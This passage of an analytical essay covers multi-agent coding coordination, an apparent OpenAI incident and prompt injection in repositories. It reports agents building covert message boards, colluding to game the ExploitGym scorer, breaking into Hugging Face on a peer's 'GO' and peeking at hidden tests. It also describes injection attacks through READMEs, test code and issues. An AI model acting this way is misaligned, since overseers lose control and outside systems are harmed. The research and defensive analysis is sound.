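More communication doesn't guarantee agreement either. One of Destefanis and Aste's chains calculated invoices in eight steps. It succeeded in nine of ten runs with two agents, nine of ten with four, and none of ten with eight. One step was supposed to pass on the tax unrounded, and the next to round everything once at the end. In the smaller teams, one agent handled both steps, but with eight agents those steps fell to two different agents, who discussed rounding in every run and never settled it.

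### The cost of working apart

Destefanis and Aste forbade coordination files, but the agents could still send messages, so their study doesn't show what happens when agents have neither. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly by giving two agents separate requests that affect the same code. For example, one request might be to ignore capitalization when sorting a list, and the other to add an option to sort in descending order. Either is easy alone, but both agents may change the same line in incompatible ways.

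On pairs of requests like this, a single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both succeeded 62% of the time. Two agents that worked simultaneously, unaware of each other, produced code that satisfied both requests only 16% of the time, even though the experimenters tried three ways of merging it. When the second agent started from the first one's finished code, success rose to 54%, and the agents used about as many tokens. Six other combinations of model and agent software showed the same pattern, with averages of 19% and 60%.

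Messages helped much less than seeing the other agent's code. Opus agents that worked simultaneously and exchanged notes in a shared file succeeded in 20% to 22% of cases, and the best messaging arrangement reached 32%. The agents usually discussed the right things but often read messages too late or failed to do what they had agreed.

The second agent overwrote the first agent's edits more often when it could see their history as well as the code, in 30% of hand-offs instead of 15%. Transcripts suggest that agents with the history mistook the other agent's edits for failed attempts at their own task, whereas agents without it treated the same code as part of the existing program.

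Working in turns also makes the second agent wait, a delay that token counts don't include. Mediratta and colleagues deliberately chose requests that were hard to combine. When requests needed only a common interface, simultaneous agents succeeded 57% of the time and agents working in turns succeeded 77% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

In *AgentRoom*, Cho and Lee (2026) avoided the waiting by letting two agents work at once in a shared folder, with a tool for claiming files. On a program for financial records, a language model gave the agents' code an average score of 0.67 out of 1, compared with 0.54 for a single agent and 0.46 for two agents in separate folders. The last score was low partly because the merging method was crude. It kept the newer version whenever both agents had written the same file, whereas Git would have reported a conflict.

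Forbidding shared state therefore does a lot of harm when agents change the same code and can neither see nor discuss each other's changes, but probably little when their tasks barely overlap. Some ways of separating agents do more of this harm than others.

### What agents read without being asked

The compiler project is a clear example of premise 1, that each agent can write something another will read. Claims were useful only because the other agents read them, and each new session relied on notes from earlier ones.

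Destefanis and Aste found that agents often look beyond the files their task requires, contrary to an objection to premise 1. In the main experiments, the files outside each team's working folder were not locked, and agents opened another agent's private prompt in 129 runs and the hidden tests for grading their work in 234. Destefanis and Aste then repeated some of the experiments with decoys in place of these files. At least one agent opened the decoy for another agent's prompt in 66% of 244 runs, and the decoy for the tests in 80%.

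The agents had not been told to look for these files, or not to. The decoy runs all used teams of eight on the specification task, where each agent lacked information that others had. This gave the agents an unusually good reason to look around, and an agent with a complete description of its task might search less. Still, an operator can't assume that an agent will read only what is addressed to it.

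All the language models in these projects were free to coordinate, and most were told to. Their behavior shows that agents can communicate through shared storage, but it doesn't show whether they would do so against their operator's wishes, as some agents did at OpenAI.

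## How isolated agents at OpenAI turned a package server into a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software. Each agent had its own sandbox and was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to write to each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within five days. OpenAI published its account in a technical report on August 26. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published the same day. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

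During the same days, agents also tampered with records of their own actions and broke into other systems, including those of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets.

### A package server and a code repository

The agents wrote to OpenAI's internal package server, which is a package repository rather than a code repository. The server ran JFrog's Artifactory software.

Much of what happened on the package server also applies to a code repository, where agents behind network isolation also share a server that keeps what they write. Wijk and colleagues explain that agents could see which packages others were fetching even before any of them wrote a message, because the package server, Artifactory, does not keep its users' activity separate. Some agents learned through this side channel that others were working alongside them.

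Other parts of this case don't apply to shared code repositories. A coding agent has to read its peers' commits, but an agent that needs a package has no reason to look for its peers' writing, so OpenAI's agents had to discover the channel first. A person usually reviews a pull request before merging it, but nobody reviewed the notes on the package server. OpenAI's agents were attacking software with several safeguards switched off, so the amount of misconduct is a poor guide to what three agents would do with a shop's invoices. A little of the traffic did pass through repositories, because some agents also shared files in Hugging Face datasets.

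### From a stray file to a message board

OpenAI's account of the message board starts with an accident on May 8, although the earliest file it found from an agent on the server dates from April 20. During a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive. The task was unintentionally impossible because the agent had no internet access. The agent kept trying and eventually attempted to reach the internet through the package server. The attempt failed but left a file behind.

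On May 12, an agent in another training run was missing a file from a protein database. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, so it left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" It doubted this would work, and the reasoning quoted in OpenAI's blog post on the incident ends with "but likely no".

The next day, other agents exploring the server began to find such notes. They added their own requests and replied to each other, and the server gradually became a message board.

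The agents communicated on this first board in May using access they already had. OpenAI had given them shared credentials for the server so that they could install packages, and the same credentials let them write files. Sharing a login also makes it harder to tell which agent wrote what.

By May 26, agents had also overcome their isolation from the internet by going through the server, partly thanks to information they had found on the board. According to Willison's timeline of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, the company began training a new "highly persistent" model on June 11, and this model could read messages left by earlier models.

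### The warnings at OpenAI

An internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board in late May and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity test and recognized that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The on-call staff still advised that the test did not have to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported.

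A further warning came late on July 4, when the agents overloaded the server and it stopped working. On July 5, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator rights on it. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a fresh copy running by July 6.

This wiped the message board, which OpenAI later described as a side effect of fixing a break-in. By its account, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board or understand what the communication meant. An earlier Fortune article, *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face* (2026), gave a different impression. It reported after the Black Hat talk that OpenAI had discovered the messages and shut the operation down in early July.

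OpenAI has only partly explained why the earlier sightings led to so little. The company writes in its technical report that new kinds of agent behavior do not always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognizing them can take several specialist teams. It also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It seems that what some staff knew about the board in May and June never reached the people handling the July break-in, who treated it as an ordinary security problem. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the matter and has since tightened its rules for escalating such findings. Wijk and colleagues could not check this part because OpenAI's response was outside their remit.

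### The second board

Testing resumed on July 7, and the agents had a new message board by July 8. OpenAI had withdrawn the shared credentials from new runs and restricted the requests agents could make to the server. But agents could still create folders there without logging in, and they now wrote their messages as folder names.

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Wijk and colleagues traced the main board to one agent that had concluded, correctly or not, that its flaw could never reveal the flag. It had spent hours creating test folders on the server in the hope of finding something useful. It had also noticed other agents' activity, and it realized that it could use folder names to ask them for help. At about 23:00 UTC on July 8 it posted its first message, which named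 the task and the problem and asked for an idea. (OpenAI dates the first entry on the new board to 16:01, which may refer to one of the test folders.)

Other agents had started a separate board about five hours earlier, but the agent that started the main one didn't know about it. So at least two agents had the idea independently, roughly a day after the tests restarted. Deleting the first board removed its messages, but the main model had been trained while that board existed, and training may have reinforced habits that the deletion didn't undo.

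Agents that found the new board were often excited. "We've found other agents!" one reasoned. They also understood messages that seem far too short for a newcomer to understand. Wijk and colleagues suggest they could do this because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. This fits Aharon and colleagues' finding that models from one family coordinate well without communicating.

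### Counting the messages

Three hours after the first request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the main board. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched had taken part. Most of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. A smaller number ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

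The raw copy of the board that OpenAI gave the investigators has about 1.2 million entries, far more than the 70,000 messages and files, because a folder name can hold only a little text. An agent sharing a file had to cut it into pieces and post each piece as a separate entry. Wijk and colleagues matched 1,048,169 entries to 5,855 files, an average of about 179 entries per file. Most of the files were compressed archives, and about a quarter were incomplete or damaged. Nearly all the remaining entries were either single messages (about 63,000) or pieces that the investigators could not match to a file.

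Of the messages the investigators could classify, a little over half shared information or ideas, a category that includes simple replies and greetings. About 27% were questions or requests. Only about 5% were openly about coordination, such as claiming a job or telling others to wait.

The agents also spread mistakes. Early on, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without exploiting anything. But some of them had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but the agents warned each other about it on the board, and many kept working for days to get around it. In another case, an agent saw two waves of container restarts and predicted when a third would come. Other agents hurried their plans in response, but no restarts came at the predicted time.

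### What the investigators could check

The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. The investigators say their review period officially began on June 26, but nearly every transcript they read dates from July 7 or later. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the events of May and most of June.

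Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. This was too much to read in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents made errors and often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agents they were reading about. The researchers also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them, though they noticed no case of it.

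To check whether their collection of transcripts was complete, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the likely author of 99, so few participants are missing, although the transcripts cover only slightly more than 90% of what these agents did on the board. I trust the number of messages more than the explanations of why agents wrote them.

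The investigators also had no access to the internal research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, so they could not rerun it to test an explanation. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

### Requests, mailboxes, holds and signatures

A typical message on the board included the sender's name, a label to use in the reply, and often the recipient's name. Agents usually named themselves after their tasks. Sometimes several agents had the same task, and these "exact duplicates" often looked for each other and teamed up.

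About ten hours after the first message, a new agent introduced itself as a duplicate of the board's founder with a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the new agent took over the research and began assigning work. While it was active, it sent roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators chose at random, nine had received an assignment that came from this coordinator, directly or through other agents. An agent could therefore work for a coordinator it had never exchanged messages with.

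Mailboxes developed more slowly. On the evening of July 9, an agent made a folder for messages to itself and announced it, but no one used it. About five hours later, another agent had trouble with the length of the board's main list and had the same idea, apparently independently. It asked its peers to put replies in its new inbox, then tried to write to a peer's inbox, which did not exist because the convention was only minutes old. Later that day, a third agent opened an inbox, and seven minutes later a fourth looked at it and copied the pattern. The investigators counted about 19,500 messages that used mailboxes by the end of July 13.

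Agents also had to avoid interfering with each other's work, the same problem that Carlini's agents solved with claim files. They posted "HOLD" to ask others to wait, "VETO" to reject a proposal and "GO" to approve one, and they named owners for shared files. Once, a shared file disappeared while its owner was silent. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was supposed to write there. The teammate looked up how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown and restored the file when no one objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

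But nothing enforced these rules. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody answered. Another found that someone had overwritten its files despite its hold. A third complained that a group of agents was blocking its work and "ignored our pause requests". The board had no equivalent of Git's check, which rejects a push that would discard another agent's commit.

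Any agent could also post under any name. On the morning of July 13, an agent admitted that it had confused two names, posted as another agent and triggered an action by mistake. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. An agent signs with a secret key and publishes a matching key, which anyone can use to check the signature. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages.

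A valid signature showed only that a message came from whoever had published the key under that name, not that the sender had any right to give orders. No person or trusted system had confirmed the names. At least one agent also appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature, and then reported that it had acted "per SIGNED" authorization.

### Unsolved tasks, long runs and multi-agent training

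Many agents turned to the board because they were stuck. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. OpenAI found that these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Some of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, the test's creators estimate that an agent cannot exploit the intended flaw in 30% to 40% of the target programs.

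Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them reason, and some ran for days. OpenAI's interpretation is that persistence led agents to try more doubtful methods, but they may also just have had more time to come across the board. The two causes are hard to separate because an agent with an unsolvable task has no natural point at which to stop. OpenAI does not report how often agents with solvable tasks joined when they ran equally long.

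Neither cause explains why stuck agents would ask each other for help. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams, with a tool that lets agents on the same task delegate work and message each other. OpenAI believes the models generalized from this training and began to look for collaborators even without the tool. In a review of earlier training runs, it found rare cases where an agent left a note in a shared system, usually as a reminder to itself or to test the system. Other agents found the note, inferred that they were not alone and used the same system to communicate.

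This sequence resembles the termites' stigmergy. At the example company, the same process could start with a progress file that the bug-fixing agent writes for its own next session.

The evidence for OpenAI's explanation is suggestive but incomplete. In one training run of the main model, the rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, while the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. So the training seems to have changed what the agents communicated more than how often. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a model that had no multi-agent training, and the investigators were not asked to study the training. A simpler explanation for part of the rise is that notes from other agents sometimes helped an agent succeed, and training rewards success however the agent achieves it.

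### An agent that took "GO" as authorization

On the second board, agents increasingly treated each other's messages as orders or permission. In the clearest example, an agent was considering running code on Hugging Face's systems. It paused, reasoning that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", because its task covered only the test program and not an outside company. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent then reasoned, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!", and continued.

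The agent that wrote "GO" was another participant in the same test, and nobody at OpenAI had given it authority to permit this. Agents had been using the word on the board to signal whose turn it was, but the first agent took it to mean that the action was allowed.

OpenAI quotes only a few lines of the agent's reasoning, so the agent might have gone ahead without the message. But other agents also deferred to their peers. One reasoned that attacking an outside system was beyond the intended scope, but concluded "We should continue" because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

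Some agents declined to take part. One read that others were breaking into Hugging Face's servers and reasoned, "clearly unethical. We won't." Another concluded that it should stay out of what was "clearly infrastructure hacking", and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. Agents could also restrain one another. One that had found access to an email account asked on the board whether to write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first dropped the idea.

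Such refusals were uncommon. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90% soon took part, at least briefly. Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns came up in the agents' reasoning but rarely limited their actions.

### Was it collusion?

Communication between agents is unauthorized if their operator meant to keep them apart and did not provide the means they use. By this standard, the board was unauthorized from the first note, even if a request for a missing file is harmless. The May board closely fits NIST's definition of a covert channel because the agents cooperated against the operator's intentions without exceeding their access rights.

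Collusion, a narrower term, usually means that parties who are supposed to act independently cooperate in secret to cheat someone who relies on their independence, as when companies agree on their bids for a contract. The May 12 note was not collusion in this sense, because the agent was only trying to get a file its task required.

The July board comes much closer, and I think it is fair to call it collusion against the test. ExploitGym was supposed to measure what each agent could do by itself, but hundreds of agents worked together to get a passing score without solving their tasks as intended. They also knew OpenAI didn't want this. Their instructions were to use only the specified flaw, and in the sample of transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked for this, no agent concluded that the cheating was part of the task.

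It is less clear that the agents colluded against the people at OpenAI. They tried hard to mislead the automatic scorer, but the investigators found very little reasoning about how to hide from humans. The messages were mostly in abbreviated English, on a server that OpenAI's staff could open, and staff had found the earlier board in June. But no agent alerted a human, though a search of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered it. One thought that reporting was not its task, and another saw no way to reach anyone outside. An operator who relied on agents to report each other's misconduct would have learned nothing, even if the agents had no plan to hide it.

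The agents' motives also differed from those of companies that fix their bids. Each company expects to profit, and a common way to break up such a group is to make betrayal more profitable. Most agents on the board did hope to gain something. Of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in learning about the scorer or gaining access to it. But 21 also wanted to help their peers or the group. Some agents, including one that reasoned "We should obey collective," agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks so that others could learn from the result.

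Many of these volunteers had little budget left or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they sacrificed less than it might seem. Others had plenty of budget left but gave in after their peers pressed them. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing. Operators therefore can't assume that agents with separate tasks and scores will each look after only their own results.

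## When text in a repository acts as an instruction

On OpenAI's second message board, an agent took a peer's "GO" as permission. Software projects are full of text that tells the reader what to do, and most of it is legitimate. READMEs explain how to install the program, contributor guides explain how to format a change, and reviewers tell authors what to fix. An agent has to follow some of this text to be useful, but if it followed all of it, anyone who can write in the repository could give it orders.

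### Why a model has no built-in boundary

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. For example, a well-written web shop sends its database a fixed command with a blank for the customer's name. The database treats whatever fills the blank as a name, even if the customer typed a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the user's request and the files in the same text.

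Developers try to make up for this with role tags, which label each passage as coming from the system prompt, the user, the model itself or a tool. They train the model to rank the system prompt above the user and to treat a tool's output as information, never as a command. A file that a coding agent opens arrives as tool output, so the model should notice the tag and treat any order in the file as data. But the model learned this behavior in training, and nothing forces it to behave this way every time.

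In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well models keep track of the tags. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify, from a model's internal activity, which role it assigns to each piece of text. They used the same web texts in different tags as training examples, so the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The probe gave the model's reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning with the original tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as a user's message. The role the model assigned to these passages therefore depended on how they were written and hardly at all on their tags.

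The probe also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% when measured confusion about roles was lowest to 70% when it was highest.

A model can also resist an injection without tracking roles, if it learned in training what typical attacks look like. Ye and colleagues suspect that current defenses rely mostly on this. If they are right, a model that resists known attacks may still follow a request that doesn't resemble them, such as a polite note from another agent about which page to leave alone. They tested models up to the GPT-5 family, so newer ones may be better at tracking roles.

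### Why a codebase makes this harder

The wording of an instruction in a repository is a poor guide to whether an agent should follow it. A sentence that gives orders to an AI would be suspicious on a web page about the weather, but in a repository it may just be part of the build instructions.

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub for text that the site hides from human readers but that agents receive, and used language models to sort the results. When they checked 1,019 texts that a model had labelled as attacks, only 32 were attacks. Another 101 were notes from projects to their own agents, written in a commanding tone that resembled an attack. The model had also mislabelled 11 real attacks as harmless attempts to steer what an agent writes. The human reviewers could do better because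 they looked up who had written each text and which program or agent was supposed to read it.

An agent has to ask the same questions, and the answers depend partly on how the text reached it.

| Text | How it reaches the agent | Who can write it | What authority it should have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | The agent's software loads them at the start | Anyone whose change gets merged, including other agents | Standing rules for the project, below the user's request |
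| Code comments, documentation, commit messages, test output | The agent comes across them during a task | Contributors, other agents, authors of packages | Information about the code and how to work on it |
| Issues, pull request descriptions and comments on them | A person or an automated job passes them on, or the agent looks them up | On a public project, usually anyone with an account | A report or a wish, until someone in charge adopts it |

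Anyone who writes a package that the tests use can put a sentence in front of the agent, because the package can print any text into the test output. That output may still look like the most trustworthy of these sources, because the agent's own computer produced it.

Issues are also confusing because they often define the agent's task. If the operator tells the bug-fixing agent to "fix issue 12", the operator is asking it to resolve the complaint about the dates, not to follow a request further down the issue to print its passwords. Keeping the repository private helps only partly, because an employee may still paste a customer's email into an issue.

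Most legitimate instructions in a repository need no authority, because an agent would have a reason to follow them even if they were phrased as statements. If "Run make build" became "this project builds with make build", an agent that has to build the project would still have a reason to run it. But if "Send the logs to this address" became "someone wants the logs at this address", the agent would have no reason to send them. This test doesn't protect against false statements, which can work as well as orders. If a README wrongly says that installation requires a certain download, an agent that believes it will download the file. Operators therefore have to decide which sources their agents should believe, as well as whose instructions they should follow.

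### A test command, an edited instruction file and a to-do comment

Suppose the contributor guide includes an instruction to run the tests before opening a pull request. The instruction is legitimate, because an agent that has changed the code needs to check it anyway. But the tests can contain any code, so everyone who has contributed a test can choose some of what the agent runs. The bug-fixing agent may have written some of those tests an hour ago.

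Suppose the documentation agent adds a line to AGENTS.md saying that all dates must have the day first. If a person reads the line and merges it, it becomes a project rule, and it no longer matters much that an agent wrote it. But a reviewing agent that opens the unmerged branch to test it may load the edited file as its own standing instructions before anyone has approved the change. This happens because the agent's software identifies instructions by the file's name, when it should follow the new line only after someone has approved it.

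It is harder to tell whether a to-do comment is an instruction. The bug-fixing agent might write "TODO: remove this check once all customers use the new format", and another agent might find the comment a week later. The second agent can't tell from the comment who should do the work, and it may not know which format the customers use. A person may have merged the comment along with the code, but approving a file that contains a plan is not an order to carry it out. An agent asked to correct a spelling mistake in that file should leave the check alone and perhaps mention the comment.

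In Carlini's compiler project, the same comment would have been closer to an assignment, because Carlini had told most of the agents to find their own next task. A note from a peer gets its authority from the operator's instructions about such notes.

### What a peer may ask for

The same goes for direct requests. When the reviewing agent asks for a missing test, the bug-fixing agent should usually add it, because the operator set up the reviewing agent to make such requests. The reviewing agent's role doesn't extend to asking for a new release or access to the customer database. A peer also can't give a permission it doesn't have, and the mistake in the "GO" episode was to act as if it could.

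Many real projects already let their agents instruct each other in public. Nakibly and Babo confirmed 2,281 hidden texts for AI readers in issues, pull requests and comments. Of these, 1,519 were notes from a project to its own agents or their tools, and most of those notes were used by agents to coordinate with other agents. In one project, an agent that wants a task posts a hidden claim under the issue, waits eight seconds and reads the thread again, and the agent with the earliest claim gets the task. Such notes rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million new issues and pull requests between June and September 2026.

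Project insiders wrote 94% of the notes, but they are plain text in public threads, so anyone who can comment could post an imitation. An imitation could do serious damage in the ten projects where Nakibly and Babo found 47 notes that record an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. They saw no attack that copied a project's real notes, and they did not examine whether the software that reads the notes verifies who posted them.

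One recommendation is to accept such notes only from trusted accounts. This works less well if several agents share an account, as they did on OpenAI's package server, or if a trusted account passes on other people's words. In a small game project, a bot turned players' wishes into issues, which a coding agent then implemented. One player's wish included a backdoor that would secretly benefit that player. Checking the account that posted the issue would have identified only the project's bot, not the player.

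### How often planted text works

Researchers usually measure injections by their success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent follows the planted instructions. These rates vary so much between studies that they mean little without the test conditions.

Some of the highest attack success rates come from READMEs. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) added instructions to leak a private file to the READMEs of 500 real projects and had an agent install the software. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, sent the file in up to 85% of attempts. That model was already old when the study appeared, so the figure is mostly of historical interest. The researchers also asked 15 people to review such READMEs for clarity, without telling them to look for attacks, and none of them identified the planted instructions as suspicious.

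Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, examined how the layout of a repository changes the result. They asked an agent to explain what a codebase does, after adding a line that told it to run a harmless script. The script had nothing to do with the request, so running it showed that the planted line had worked. They also separated two steps that a single success rate hides:

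success rate = share of runs in which the agent opens the file × share of those runs in which it then complies

When the line was in the main README, agents opened the file in about nine of ten runs, whatever the project's layout. After opening it, they complied 47.6% of the time in projects with little internal structure and 30.6% of the time in the most complex ones, for overall success rates of 44.0% and 26.5%. Location mattered more when the line was in a source file. The success rate was 38% two folders down and 8.5% four folders down, partly because agents opened the deeper files less often.

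Instruction files load automatically, so for them the first factor is always 1. Day and colleagues describe them as the most successful place they tested for planting a request. Automatic loading can also help the defense. When they added a rule to AGENTS.md against running scripts from the repository, the success rate of a request planted in the README fell from 25.7% to 10.2%. They don't expect the rule to stop an attacker who rewords the request. All these figures come from one open model, gpt-oss-120b, with one kind of agent software and one request, so the differences between layouts are more informative than the rates themselves.

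Comments in code can also contain such text. *CodeSentinel* (2026) proposes a filter that checks the parts of a program most likely to contain hidden instructions for unusual text and for effects on the model's output. The filter outperformed three earlier code filters on six recent kinds of attack.

### When the planted text is code

An agent can also run harmful code without following any written instruction in the repository. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, planted code in 20 real projects that would send a secret to a simulated attacker if it ran. They kept this code fixed and varied the user's request across 1,920 runs of OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4.

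| The user's request | Runs in which the secret got out |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

The planted code was in a test file for every task except installation, where it was in a configuration file. The fairest comparison is therefore between running the tests and fixing a bug, where the user's request alone made a large difference. An agent fixing a bug may run only a few of the tests, and it reads code to decide what to change. An agent asked to run the tests tends to treat the files as tools for the task. Even in runs where it had read the planted file, it warned the user only 11.3% of the time, compared with 35.7% for installation.

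How the user phrased the request mattered less. With very short, vague requests, the secret leaked in 19.4% of runs, compared with 24.2% for the standard wording. Zhu and colleagues give two contradictory explanations, that the agent explores the project more thoroughly and discovers the planted code, and that it does less. In their worked example, which fits the second explanation, the agent made 37 tool calls instead of 52, ran two test commands instead of six, and never reached the planted code.

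Adding security rules to the agent's instructions led to more warnings but did not clearly reduce the number of leaks, often because the warning came after the code had run.

In these runs, the agent did what its user asked, but someone else had decided what "the tests" would do. At the example company, the bug-fixing agent can decide what its tests do when another agent runs them.

Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Horse*, built a tool that automatically plants harmful code and revises it whenever the target agent notices it. They tested the tool on four commercial agents with four kinds of harm: leaking data, deleting files, altering security settings and adding a backdoor. It eventually succeeded in 384 of 536 cases (72%). This rate is per repository after repeated attempts, which averaged five to eight depending on the harm, so it isn't comparable with the rates above.

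Persistence made the attack much more effective. The simplest of the four baselines, a single attempt at a random place in the code, leaked data from DeepSeek's agent in 2.9% of repositories and never deleted files. The full tool leaked data in 76.5% and deleted files in 44.1%. An agent that passes a test with fixed attacks may therefore still fail against an attacker who can keep trying and watch the results. Few outsiders can do that with a company's private agents, but another agent in the same repository can see how its peers respond.

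Yang and colleagues then tested the successful repositories on other combinations of model and agent software, covering 12 models in all. Changing the model shifted the average attack success rate by 22 to 31 percentage points, while changing the agent software shifted it by at most about 9. The attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 between 27.6% and 29.4% of the time in all four agents, and against DeepSeek V4-Flash and GLM-5.2 at least 49% of the time. An operator can therefore reduce the risk from this kind of attack more by choosing a resistant model than by switching coding tools.

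### When strangers write to an agent

Projects with many users get more issues than their maintainers can read, and some use an agent to sort and label each new one. The agent runs as an automated job on the forge, so a stranger can start it and give it text to read by opening an issue.

In December 2025, the security company Aikido disclosed that several such jobs could leak secrets. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes the one in Google's repository for Gemini CLI, its coding agent. The job copied the title and text of each issue directly into the agent's prompt. The agent had a key for Gemini, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could change issues and pull requests. It could run only four commands, but three of them were for viewing, editing and commenting on issues, so it could publish a secret by editing a public issue. Aikido demonstrated this in a private copy with test credentials,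 and Google fixed the problem within four days of the report.

Daelman adds that the same pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. By default, Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents for these jobs run only if the person who triggered them has write access to the repository. Operators can turn this check off, and when it was off in Anthropic's agent, Aikido could almost always extract a privileged token. Daelman says in CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you* that the Gemini case is "not an isolated case", because the underlying weakness is in how models treat text.

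Attempts continued after the fix. Nakibly and Babo found four more attacks on the Gemini CLI repository between March and August 2026, though their census doesn't show whether any worked. Across GitHub they found 43 attacks in issues and pull requests, about one per 3.3 million items. More than half addressed a specific agent that the project ran, and nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers had probably studied the setup first. In November 2026, 34 of the 43 were still online and unchanged. Some were in closed issues, which agents can still read when they search old reports.

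The Cline case in February 2026 had wider consequences. Cline is a coding agent, and its developers also used an agent to sort issues. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, that agent could run shell commands and create and edit files, and any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an issue's title could inject instructions. According to the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Khan's last email to the company, on February 7, went unanswered, and Khan published the flaw on February 9. Cline merged a fix about 30 minutes later and deleted the vulnerable jobs. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Khan reports testing the flaw on a copy of Cline's repository. The timeline also lists test issues that someone else opened in the real repository on January 31.

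On February 17, someone used a stolen token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program on npm. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) reports that the only change was an extra step that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. The version was available for about eight hours before Cline replaced it and revoked the token. The incident did not affect Cline's extensions for code editors.

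SafeDep links the release to the flaw in the issue-sorting job. If the thief got the token that way, the February 9 fix came too late, because the token kept working for another eight days.

### What the newest rates mean for premise 2

Newer models resist injections much better than those in the README study. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition, organized with frontier laboratories and government AI institutes, in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. The agents' tasks involved coding, using other tools and controlling a computer. An attempt succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and concealed it. Attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. A model's family and training mattered more to these rates than its general ability.

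Smaller tests give both higher and lower figures. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), ordinary injections in files, emails and web pages succeeded in seven of 30 cases (23.3%) against Codex and five of 30 (16.7%) against Claude Code, which ran on the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 real attacks from GitHub against five recent models, using harmless imitation tools. Four models never complied. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, complied fully or partly with eight attacks (19%). Seven of those eight targeted agents that sort issues, a job for which operators are likely to choose such a model. Each model gave only one response per attack, so the replay could not show what would have happened over a longer run.

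These results bear mainly on the narrower version of premise 2, that reading a text can change which task an agent pursues. This has become rare for the best models, at least with familiar attacks, but it can still be likely to happen at least once when agents read a lot. If each attempt succeeds 0.5% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, since an agent that resists a text once will probably resist it again, so an attacker who repeats the same text would have a lower chance of success. An injection that also causes agents to copy it into other repositories could have a higher one.

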